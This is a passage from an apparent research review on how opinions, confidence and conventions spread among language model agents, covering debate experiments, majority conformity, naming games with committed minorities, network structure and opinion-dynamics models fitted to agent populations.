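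If confidence was such a poor guide to the truth, the models' arguments must have accounted for much of their influence. Qwen3 was more persuasive than DeepSeek-R1, but it also made fuller arguments. Its debate messages had a median length of 739 characters, against 249 for DeepSeek-R1, and over a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's messages had 100 characters or fewer. Vamosi and Forkert ran no debates without confidence scores, so they can't tell whether the scores themselves were persuasive or whether more confident models argued better.

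Models that changed their minds often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one, while models that kept their answer didn't become less confident after criticism. Under Moussaïd's rule for people, those who change their minds gain confidence more slowly. If D were such a model, it might therefore arrive at the second launch meeting more confident than a person who had changed their mind, although no model in this experiment had to defend a new opinion to another group.

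### Confidence in the model, in its words and in its role

These experiments measure confidence in different ways, and the measures don't always agree. Some use the model's internal word probabilities, and others use a score that the model states in its message. A role such as "doctor" can also make a model seem confident even when it is uncertain.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared agents' confidence, measured by word probabilities, with the quality of their arguments about how to grade essays. One agent argued for a grade, another looked for flaws in the argument, and a separate language model judged the reasoning of both. Confidence was about twice as strongly related to judged quality for the agent arguing for a grade as for its critic. When a sound argument was compared with one that had serious failures in reasoning, confidence was higher for the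 sound argument 80% of the time for the first agent and 63% for the critic, where chance would give 50%.

Putting a belief into words can also distort it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores each agent's belief as a number outside the text and compares it with the belief that listeners infer from the agent's messages. The GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama shifted them all downwards, and Claude mainly exaggerated negative ones. When agents were not anchored to their initial beliefs, one-sided distortions built up until the group agreed confidently on a wrong value. Anchored agents stayed much closer to the correct value. An opinion passed from A through D to E would be distorted in this way twice.

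An agent's assigned role also affects its influence. Bause and colleagues told some agents that they were an excellent mathematician or a respectable doctor, and others that they were a careless student or a rookie who always makes mistakes. The roles had a fairly large effect on how much weight agents gave one another, and the effect was similar across models. Bause and colleagues take this as a sign that perceived confidence matters. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites findings that agents with high-status roles persuade more and that apparent experts can lead an agent to abandon correct reasoning.

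But telling an agent that it always makes mistakes may also make its arguments worse and its answers easier to change. To isolate the effect of seeming confident, an experimenter would have to give listeners the same argument each time and change only the role or score attached to it.

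## When language model agents follow the majority instead

When language model agents change their answers in a debate, they usually move towards the answer that already has the most support, even though more confident agents tend to gain more influence. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether pieces of code were correct, then showed each model the verdicts and reasons of the other six. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority of those six. This experiment and the others below used single groups without shared members.

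### Right and wrong majorities in logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested debate on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who can do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about one another. In teams of three or four, each agent first solved the puzzle alone, and then the team discussed the characters one at a time. Agents could revise their answers after each discussion, and a final majority vote decided each role.

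With every model, agents that began a discussion in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, but in only 3.6% in one team using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Agents in a minority didn't always give in. Those that started with the right answer kept it more often than those that started with a wrong answer corrected it, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a bias towards the agent's first answer.

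The gap between 97% and 34% probably overstates the effect of the majority. Majorities are mostly right about easy characters and wrong about hard ones, so many agents in wrong majorities might have stayed wrong even if they had reconsidered alone. The study did not test this.

Agents seldom overturned a wrong majority, but when they did, final accuracy rose more than after any other kind of change, especially in larger puzzles. Debate also helped when agents started without a clear majority. They got 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right than agents who started with one, after adjusting for initial accuracy and other factors. Overall, the share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters and from 3% to 36% with eight. Some of this gain may have come from the extra attempts, because agents wrote out a full solution again after every discussion.

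### Separating numbers from capability

Logic puzzles have right answers, so a majority's success may partly reflect better reasoning. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) used questions without agreed answers, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income or keep the death penalty. (This is a different Choi from the one behind the martingale result on identical agents.) In 2,600 simulated debates, agents argued for or against a proposal, and after each of three turns a neutral agent, GPT-4o, picked the debater it found most persuasive.

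The researchers varied the number of debaters on each side and whether they ran on a larger or smaller model from the same company. The neutral agent had its own leanings on most topics, so the table averages each side's results over debates where it argued for the proposal and debates where it argued against it.

| First side against second side | Turns the first side won | Expected if the neutral agent picked a debater at random |
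|---|---|---|
| Two debaters against one, equally capable | 64% | 67% |
| One larger model against one smaller | 67% | 50% |
| Two larger models against one smaller | 79% | 67% |
| One larger model against two smaller | 62% | 33% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that both numbers and capability attract the neutral agent, and that capability matters more. Their estimated effect sizes are 0.07 for numbers and 0.17 for capability.

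Given the last column, the experiment is weak evidence for majority pressure. The neutral agent chose a debater rather than a side, so a side with two debaters had two chances of winning. Two equally capable debaters won slightly less often than they would have by chance. When Choi and colleagues raised the ratio to eight to one in other debates, support for the larger side grew, but picking a debater at random would also favour a side of eight 89% of the time.

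The evidence for capability is better, since one larger model beat two smaller ones. But much of the effect came from one very weak model. In one-on-one debates, Qwen2.5 7B beat the 3B version in 83% of turns, while the larger models in the other three pairs won only 57% to 63%. The neutral agent also had no announced opinion to give up, so it was more like a judge than an outnumbered group member.

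### When minority views fade

Some of Choi's outnumbered or weaker debaters ended the debate by declaring "complete agreement" with their opponents. The researchers compare this to the spiral of silence, a theory the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. According to the theory, people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the opinion seem even less popular and silences more people.

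In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern among agents that have no obvious reason to fear isolation. One hundred agents rated a new film from 1 to 10, one after another. In some runs each agent had a persona with its own job and interests, and in some each agent saw the average of all earlier ratings.

| | Agents see the average so far | Agents don't see it |
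|---|---|---|
| Different personas | Opinions start mixed, then one side grows and the other fades | Opinions stay mixed |
| No personas | Ratings settle on one side early and stay there | Nearly all ratings are positive |

Minority views therefore faded only when agents had both different personas and information about earlier ratings. The personas seem to matter because they create disagreement, and without them hardly any agents hold a minority view.

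The average also makes an early lead hard to reverse. If 50 agents have given an average rating of 7, an agent that rates the film 2 lowers the average only to 6.9. A late dissenter therefore has little effect on what the next agent sees, however confident it is. The agents in this experiment also had no way to express confidence.

Calling the result silence is misleading, because every agent had to give a rating. The prompt also presented the running average as the film's average rating, which is a reasonable clue to its quality, so an agent could follow it without any social pressure.

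Public agreement can also hide private dissent. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated groups of 10 to 40 agents in which 80% privately opposed a policy. Between 55% and 65% of these dissenters conformed in public, with no clear trend by group size, so the 20% who supported the policy could seem to have won. But the prompt told dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment is better evidence that they can follow such an instruction than that they would conform without it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise, which suggests that yielding doesn't always erase the earlier view.

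### How much agreement comes from the other agents

Agents may also converge because they reconsider their answers. Shu tested this by repeating the code experiment with less information about the other judges, or none. The seven judges were initially unanimous on 43% of the 280 pieces of code that Shu could compare across all conditions.

| What each judge received before answering again | Unanimous verdicts afterwards |
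|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% |
| A request to look again, without others' verdicts | 84% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 94% |

About four fifths of the increase thus occurred without any contact between the judges. Seeing the others' verdicts mainly affected which way judges changed their answers. Even when those verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes were towards the majority shown. Seeing the others' reasons added only about four points to unanimity, so persuasion by argument played a small part at most. These figures describe fairly easy cases, because Shu had to drop every case in which a judge gave an unreadable answer, and such answers were most common when the judges disagreed.

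The models also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. After seeing the others' real opinions on the same pieces of code, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The models ranked in almost the same order when the opinions were random. An agent's underlying model may therefore determine whether it keeps its verdict against a majority, regardless of the arguments.

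Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used a similar control with five GPT-4o agents on academic questions where the agents initially disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer after seeing the others' choices.

The researchers then controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. When none did, the agent ended up right 5.6% of the time. One right peer against three wrong ones raised this only to 14.0%. It was 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three. The increase from one to two is so large partly because the second right peer also replaces a wrong one, which removes the wrong majority.

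If C joined D in the second launch meeting, E would hear two people on each side. Hao's results, like Asch's, suggest that two shared members could have much more than twice the effect that one does. But in Hao's experiment, the extra participant was always right, and no participant had to bring an opinion from another group.

Being right did help somewhat, regardless of how many peers agreed. After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents with at least one right peer adopted a right answer 33% of the time, while right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. But this didn't improve the group's decisions. Majority votes were right 77.35% of the time both after agents exchanged answers and reasons and after they reconsidered alone.

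### Deciding when to overrule the majority

A program might recognise that a minority is right even when the minority can't persuade the other agents. *Minority Sentinel* attempts this with debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions. The lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Siding with the lone agent on only those 175 questions would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

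The program estimates the probability that the lone agent is right from 22 signals:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it offered new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the agents gave at the start.
- Eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments, such as whether the majority's reasoning has gaps and how many agents switched without a good reason.

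The three signals the program used most all concern endorsements. If the minority's reasoning gets nearly as much support as the majority's, the majority's lead is less trustworthy. The program did not use the agents' stated confidence as a signal.

LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, learns from questions with known answers how to weigh the signals. The program overrules the majority only if the estimated probability is above a threshold, because each wrong reversal cancels out a right one.

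| Rule for two-to-one splits | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The gain is real but small, and the program missed 136 of the 175 minorities that were right. The reported gain may also be a little too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same data they used to report the results. With one threshold for all questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

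Three of the nine wrong reversals involved ambiguous questions. In the other six, the lone agent was wrong but behaved like one that was right, so persistence is an unreliable sign that an agent is right. These agents held their positions, offered arguments that seemed independent or reasoned with apparent confidence.

The paper suggests that GPT-4o did poorly as a judge because it shares the debaters' blind spots. Another explanation, from Shu, is that debate removes the disagreement that would have pointed to likely errors. Before the code judges saw one another's opinions, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, all 22 remaining wrong verdicts were unanimous, so a program that acts only on split votes could not have corrected any of them.

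### Why confident agents can still have influence

Several experiments in which confidence helped, such as Lin and Hooi's and *CRAwDAD*, had only two agents and therefore no majority. Bause and colleagues studied groups of five, but the most confident agent may often have been in the majority, because all five ran on the same model. When a model assigns a high probability to an answer, most of its copies will give that answer. The most influential agent could then simply have been the most confident member of the majority.

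Wu and colleagues directly tested the effect of showing agents one another's confidence scores. Accuracy rose by an estimated 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range of about −1 to +6, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the gains in Lin and Hooi's debates. Lin and Hooi calibrated their scores, and Zhu and colleagues trained agents to use theirs, so visible scores may matter only if they are informative and agents can use them.

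The experimental evidence is strongest for the effect of how many agents agree at the start, because Hao and colleagues controlled that number directly. But their agents didn't differ in stated confidence, so the experiment can't show how confident a lone agent would have to be to outweigh three others.

The evidence on how being able to check an answer affects conformity is less direct. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on nine tasks and found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. Models that solved at least 70% of the problems alone conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in an early version of Asch's experiment. The paper also cites a finding that models conform more when they are less confident at the start. Confidence can therefore help an agent resist the majority without helping it persuade other agents.

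However, the answer to a hard question can still be easy to check. Once one agent points out an arithmetic error, another can verify it line by line. This may be why *Minority Sentinel* recovered the right answer from a minority in 11 of 16 cases on mathematics problems but only 3 of 54 on common-sense questions. The two sets of questions differ in many other ways, though, and none of the experiments gave agents the same question with and without a means of checking the answer.

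Agents that share a model often agree from the start. In Zhu and colleagues' debates, five copies of Qwen initially gave an average of only 1.45 different answers, and five copies of Llama gave 1.92. Many of these groups had no minority. Using different models creates more disagreement, and Wu and colleagues found that it modestly improved accuracy when the team included strong models. But it doesn't remove majority pressure, which also appeared among Shu's seven judges, all from different companies.

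Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* counts the majority as right whenever its three agents split and the minority was wrong. By this method, the agents were right about 74% of the time when they were unanimous, no more often than the majority was when they split. If both sides were wrong in some of the splits, unanimous answers were more reliable than this comparison suggests, but still far from certain to be right.

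None of these experiments varied both a speaker's stated confidence and the number of its opponents while keeping its argument the same. The comparison by Choi and colleagues comes closest, but it varied capability instead of confidence. Varying confidence could show how many opponents an agent's stated confidence can offset, and whether that number falls when the agent is wrong.

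## Committed minorities in large populations of language model agents

In a debate, an agent's influence depends partly on how good its arguments are. Naming games remove this factor because no name is right and the agents exchange only names. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game to measure how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention among language model agents. None of the populations in this section had overlapping groups.

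### How 24 agents agree on a name

At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt contains the rules, its recent score and its last five conversations, but doesn't mention the wider population. The program shuffles the list every time, so no letter gains an advantage from its position.

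Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters reliably settled on one with all four models: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. When agents with empty memories chose between Q and M, they picked each about half the time, yet populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and in 26 of 40 with Claude.

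Ashery and colleagues traced this bias through the first three conversations of Llama 3.1 agents. After a match, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch, it almost always switches to its partner's. Agents do this equally for Q and M, so their second choices are still balanced. The bias appears after two mismatches, when an agent that played M and then Q returns to M 85% of the time, but one that played Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time. By the third conversation, 56% of choices are M, so M is more likely to produce a match, which leads agents to repeat it.

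### From 2% to 67%

The researchers measured critical mass by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding committed agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else. The favoured letter is M, which populations usually settled on by themselves.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M (favoured) | Needed to overturn Q |
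|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, a committed group of 67% is a majority. Claude had the weakest collective bias and was the only model for which both letters were equally hard to overturn.

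The 2% figure is less reliable than the others because it rests on three runs instead of ten, and the Llama 3 agents remembered three conversations instead of five. It is still clear that a committed minority's chances of success depended heavily on the model and on whether the minority promoted the letter the model favoured.

Critics objected that such behaviour looks the same as models repeating what they learned about naming games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that unbiased agents produced a collective bias, and that the tipping points match human experiments and theory. The first point is stronger because the bias also appeared when Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings. The second overstates the match, since Claude's 21% is close to the 25% that overturned conventions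 among people, but a range from 2% to 67% would fit almost any prediction.

### Replacing the model with a table

Running a language model for every choice is too expensive in populations of thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by recording in advance how a model responds to every possible memory.

This works because the game is so simple. With two words, each remembered conversation has four possible forms (two choices for the agent times two for its partner). An agent that remembers up to five conversations can therefore be in only

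1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off the scores it assigned to the two words, w_1 and w_2. They turned the scores into probabilities with

P(word 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_1 − w_2)/T))

where T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. At their setting of 0.5, a word whose score is higher by 1 has an 88% chance of being chosen. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word with the listed probability. Populations simulated this way behaved much like populations that ran the model itself.

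The shortcut reliably shows how these models play this game, but the simulated agents can't persuade one another with reasons. The shortcut would not work for debates, where agents can say an unlimited number of things.

### Why larger populations are more predictable

Flint and colleagues extracted tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They used eleven word pairs from a benchmark for social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his" or "young" and "old". Models with nearly the same individual preferences could produce opposite conventions. Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

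Larger populations settled on the favoured word more often. In a small population, a few chance matches at the start can spread either word to everyone before the model's bias has much effect, but in a large one these chance effects average out. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew.

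Above a certain population size, the favoured word won every time. This threshold ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above the threshold, the shared word no longer counts as a norm, because a word is a norm only if the population could have settled on a different one.

In a large population that starts with no established word, luck therefore does little to help a minority that promotes the other word. But once everyone uses that word, it can sometimes survive. Its supporters may need many committed agents to get everyone to use it, but fewer or none to keep it in use.

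### Connections matter more than numbers

In these populations, anyone could meet anyone. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same four models and eleven word pairs to study what happens when agents talk only to certain others. They compared four types of network:

- a fully connected one, where everyone can meet everyone
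- a random network in which every agent has exactly four contacts
- a nearly even network, with 4.8 contacts on average
- a very uneven network, with 8.6 contacts on average, where half the agents have four or five and a few have up to 100

The critical-mass tests used 10,000 agents. Every uncommitted agent started with a memory full of the established word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that overturned that word in at least half of 200 runs. The tests covered both words of each pair as the established one, which gives 88 combinations of model, pair and direction. On the two networks where agents had unequal numbers of contacts, the tests also varied which agents were committed.

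The first two columns of numbers below are the median critical masses. The last two, calculated from the distribution of contacts, estimate how much of the population's conversation those committed agents account for.

| Committed agents | Critical mass, uneven network | Critical mass, nearly even network | Share of conversation, uneven network | Share of conversation, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
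| Best connected | 2.6% | 6.4% | 16% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% | 16% | 13% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 15.4% | 17% | 13% |

On the uneven network, the minority needed about 3% of agents if they were the best connected and 35% if they were the least connected. The best-connected minority never needed more agents than the least-connected one in any combination, but the size of the difference varied. The mean for the best-connected agents was 9%, more than three times the median, because some conventions were hard to overturn from any position.

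The estimates suggest that fewer committed agents are needed when they are well connected because they talk more often. Each link is equally likely to be used for the next conversation, so an agent with ten times as many contacts talks ten times as often. On the uneven network, the 2.5% of agents with at least 36 contacts have 55 on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population. They fill about 16% of the places in conversations (2.5% × 55/8.6), almost exactly the share that randomly placed agents need.

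So the typical minority needs about the same share of the conversation wherever its members are, but fewer agents can supply that share if they are well connected. A similar rule applied in the averaging models, where an agent's influence was its share of all the links. This result also fits the finding by Mistry and colleagues that a small minority can succeed if it communicates more than others.

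### Conventions that a model favours

Overturning the favoured word usually takes more committed agents than overturning the other word. In fully connected populations, this was true for 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, and four were tied. The table gives the median critical mass for randomly placed agents.

| Model | Established word | Fully connected | Four contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|
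| GPT-4o | Favoured | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Other | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | Favoured | 28.8% | 12.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Favoured | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Favoured | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Other | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The other agents already lean towards the favoured word, which helps a committed minority promote it. If the minority promotes the other word, that leaning works against it after every conversation. In 27 of roughly 700 tested conditions, at least 95% of the population had to be committed, and in seven of those, the entire population had to be. In all seven, the researchers had committed the least-connected agents first, so the last holdouts were the agents who took part in the most conversations.

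Sparse networks often helped the minority. One likely reason is that agents keep meeting the same few contacts. If 12% of agents are committed and everyone has four contacts, about 7% of the rest have at least two committed contacts. These agents hear the minority's word in at least half of their conversations throughout the run. In a fully connected population, every agent hears it from committed agents only 12% of the time over many conversations.

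### Exceptions with Llama

Llama departed from the general pattern. Its populations abandoned "her" and "short" without any committed agents in nearly every condition, so in those cases there was no stable convention to overturn. For six of the nine other unfavoured conventions, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention. But overturning a favoured word took a larger minority on the sparse networks than in the fully connected population, the opposite of the result for GPT-4o and Phi.

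Large, fully connected Llama populations also never agreed on "young" or "old", while those in which each agent had four fixed contacts always did. When Passaro and colleagues kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before every conversation, the populations again failed to agree. Agreement therefore depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly, which lets neighbours settle on a word together before other agents interfere.

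The network rarely changed which word won. It did so in two of 42 combinations, both with GPT-4o, excluding the two pairs on which Llama populations often failed to agree. Fully connected populations of at least 5,000 agents always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of the time with 1,000 agents and every time with 100,000. Since the reversal became stronger as the population grew, it can't be due to chance in small populations.

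### Why a hub is not a shared member

In a network of pairs, a well-connected agent talks to its contacts one at a time, so even a hub with 55 contacts never faces a majority in a single conversation. A member shared by two discussion groups can face one, as D does in the second launch meeting.

The hubs in the critical-mass tests were also committed by design, whereas D has only just changed position and could change back. The simulations of densely overlapping cores place committed agents in real groups, but those agents follow simple rules and don't use language models. The 3% figure therefore shows how much influence an agent can gain from many separate conversations, but it is not an estimate of how few shared members could convert overlapping groups.

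### Agents between clusters

D's position is closer to that of an agent who links two clusters without having unusually many contacts. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) studied such agents on eight networks of 16, in which everyone had exactly three contacts. The agents, none of them committed, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and played the naming game with ten letters, remembering their last two, five or ten conversations.

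Four of the networks mixed agents well, with short paths between any two of them. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths. Averaged over 18 runs for each network and memory length, the number of conversations before a population settled down was:

| Network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised | 926 | 190 |

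Longer memory slowed the well-mixed networks, because agents continued to act on old conversations. In the centralised networks, it helped each cluster settle quickly on its own letter. Partners there matched in about 90% of their late conversations, even though several letters survived in the population as a whole. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network.

Agents between clusters matched their partners least often. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how often the shortest paths between other agents ran through each agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a memory of five or ten, an agent that scored 0.1 above its network's average matched its partners about seven percentage points less often. These agents received different letters from different clusters, and a longer memory retained more of the conflicting letters. The same pattern appeared in all eight networks.

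This makes it doubtful that an ordinary member of two groups would carry a view unchanged from one to the other. Such an agent responds to what it hears, so it is likely to waver between the two groups' views, while agents deep inside a cluster keep hearing the same letter. A committed agent that belonged to both groups would not waver, but this experiment can't show how well it would persuade the next cluster.

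Agents' choices fitted a rule in which they predict a partner's next letter from the letters recent partners chose, and fitted it better than a rule in which they repeat whatever has earned them most. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini received 240 of the same memories, they chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time, so the behaviour is probably not specific to one model.

### Newer measurements

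The models in the critical-mass tests by Ashery and by Passaro date from 2023 to early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similarly wide range of results from newer naming games. Committed agents overturned the convention at 20% of the population with two models and at 30% or more with five. With two other models, no tested minority overturned the convention, and with another two, no convention formed.

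In five of the models, the first 20 conversations all produced a match, always on the first of ten names. Agents that agree this quickly already share a preference and aren't negotiating a convention. A minority may find such a preference much harder to dislodge than a convention that arose by chance.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on opinions instead of names. Each agent saw the current opinions of all the others and chose one of two positions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. It earned nothing for agreeing. Across 100 pairs of positions, the agents' choices closely followed

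P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents who support position A minus the share who support B, β is how strongly the model conforms, and h is its bias towards A. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent that sees 60% support for A chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow.

Now suppose that everyone supports B, and add z stubborn supporters of A for every ordinary agent. The population is in balance when m equals the average over both kinds of agent:

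m = (tanh[β(m + h)] + z) / (1 + z)

Above a critical value of z, the balance point at which most ordinary agents support B disappears. Solving the equation gives these critical masses:

| Conformity β | Bias | Stubborn agents needed, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 9% |
| 2 | None | 16% |
| 3 | None | 24% |
| 2 | 0.1 towards A | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1 towards B | 22% |

Greater conformity thus protects the established opinion. Even a fairly small bias can raise or lower the required number of stubborn agents by more than a third. The tipping points that De Marzo and colleagues observed were close to the theoretical predictions in all nine models.

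The change can also outlast the minority. On whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved 50 ordinary Gemma 3 agents to the position the model didn't favour, and the population stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, because the model's bias towards renewables was too strong. De Marzo and colleagues also found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. If so, they should be harder to convert and slower to switch back once converted.

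These agents may be unusually easy to sway. They had no memory, and the prompt didn't include their own previous opinion, so they couldn't stick to it even if the model would otherwise have done so. Every agent also saw the whole population.

A committed minority too small to win over the other agents may still keep them from agreeing. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion, but it cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 100% to zero with one Llama model and from 91% to 70% with Qwen 7B. This doesn't contradict the naming games, since 10% was also too few to win in many of those.

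Nearly all these populations consisted of copies of a single model. When *Who Is the Influencer?* mixed models from the same family in a naming game, the stronger model's preferred name took over. All the models tended to repeat the name most common in their memory, but larger ones did so more consistently. An agent may therefore get some of the advantages of commitment from the model it runs on, without being told to hold its position.

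## Which assumptions about spreading hold for language model agents

Averaging models predict how quickly agents come to agree and which opinion they agree on. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on networks of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The predicted speed was about right, but the predicted opinion was no better than a guess.

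The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started with a random position (for, against or neutral), and in every round it read its own last reply and its contacts' full replies. "Self-confident" agents were prompted to give their own opinion 80% of the weight, and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their contacts. Another model scored the replies, and Yazici and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Like the other opinion experiments below, this one used a network of pairwise links or a single group, without overlapping groups.

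### The speed of agreement

In the DeGroot model, disagreement eventually shrinks by a constant factor in each round. This factor, λ, is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, in other words the fraction of the most persistent disagreement that survives a round. The time it takes to halve the disagreement is

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln λ)

On the launch team, the most persistent disagreement is between the two meetings. Suppose A, B and C are at 1, D is at 0.5, E, F and G are at 0, and everyone has a self-weight of 0.8. A hears an average of 0.83 and moves to 0.967, while E moves to 0.033. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.933, so λ is 0.933 and the gap takes about ten rounds to halve. In one undivided group of seven, it would take 2.6 rounds to halve.

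In about 110 experiments with different networks and self-weights, the measured halving times closely matched this formula. How a population is divided into groups may therefore affect how long a minority view lasts among language model agents, even if it doesn't determine which view wins.

### The final opinion

The DeGroot forecast of whether a population would end up for, neutral or against was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The forecast accounted for how central each agent was and how much weight it gave its own opinion, so that, for example, a self-confident agent had twice the influence of an open-minded one in the same position.

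The test was hard because the initial opinions were random, so their average across 20 agents was usually close to neutral and varied little between runs. Better evidence comes from 150 experiments on Bitcoin and veganism that started with a large majority on one side. Populations that started against Bitcoin stayed against it, but those that started in favour could turn against it. On veganism, opinions drifted the other way, towards support. Yazici and colleagues attribute this to biases the model acquired in training.

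### Why a shared bias weakens confident agents

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, add a bias of this kind to the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

x_i(k+1) = s × x_i(k) + n × (average of i's contacts) + a × x_i(0) + d × b

Here b is the model's default, the position it drifts towards on a topic. The weights s (self), n (contacts), a (anchor) and d (default) add up to 1. Probine and colleagues fitted the equation to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control, then used it to predict discussions they had left out of the fitting.

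Including the default reduced the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. It helped on every topic with all three model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3), except on climate change with Gemma. Anchors to the agents' own initial opinions added almost nothing. Their weight never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts kept reminding agents of their initial stance.

Mathematically, the default is also an anchor, but it ties every agent to the same position. Once opinions have settled, the self-weight no longer matters, and the default accounts for a share d/(1 − s) of each agent's opinion. With the fitted values, this share is between 51% and 92%.

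Suppose that A is fully committed to 1, the model's default is 0 and all seven agents meet in one group. If the default has half the weight in each of the other six agents' opinions, the formula for anchored agents gives A an influence share of 1/(1 + 6 × 0.5), or 25%, and the others end at 0.125. If the default has 90% of the weight, A's share is 16% and the others end at 0.016. If the other six had no default or other anchor, they would all end at 1. A is already fully committed, so it can't gain influence by becoming more stubborn. If the default were 1, the other six would end up agreeing with A even if A never spoke.

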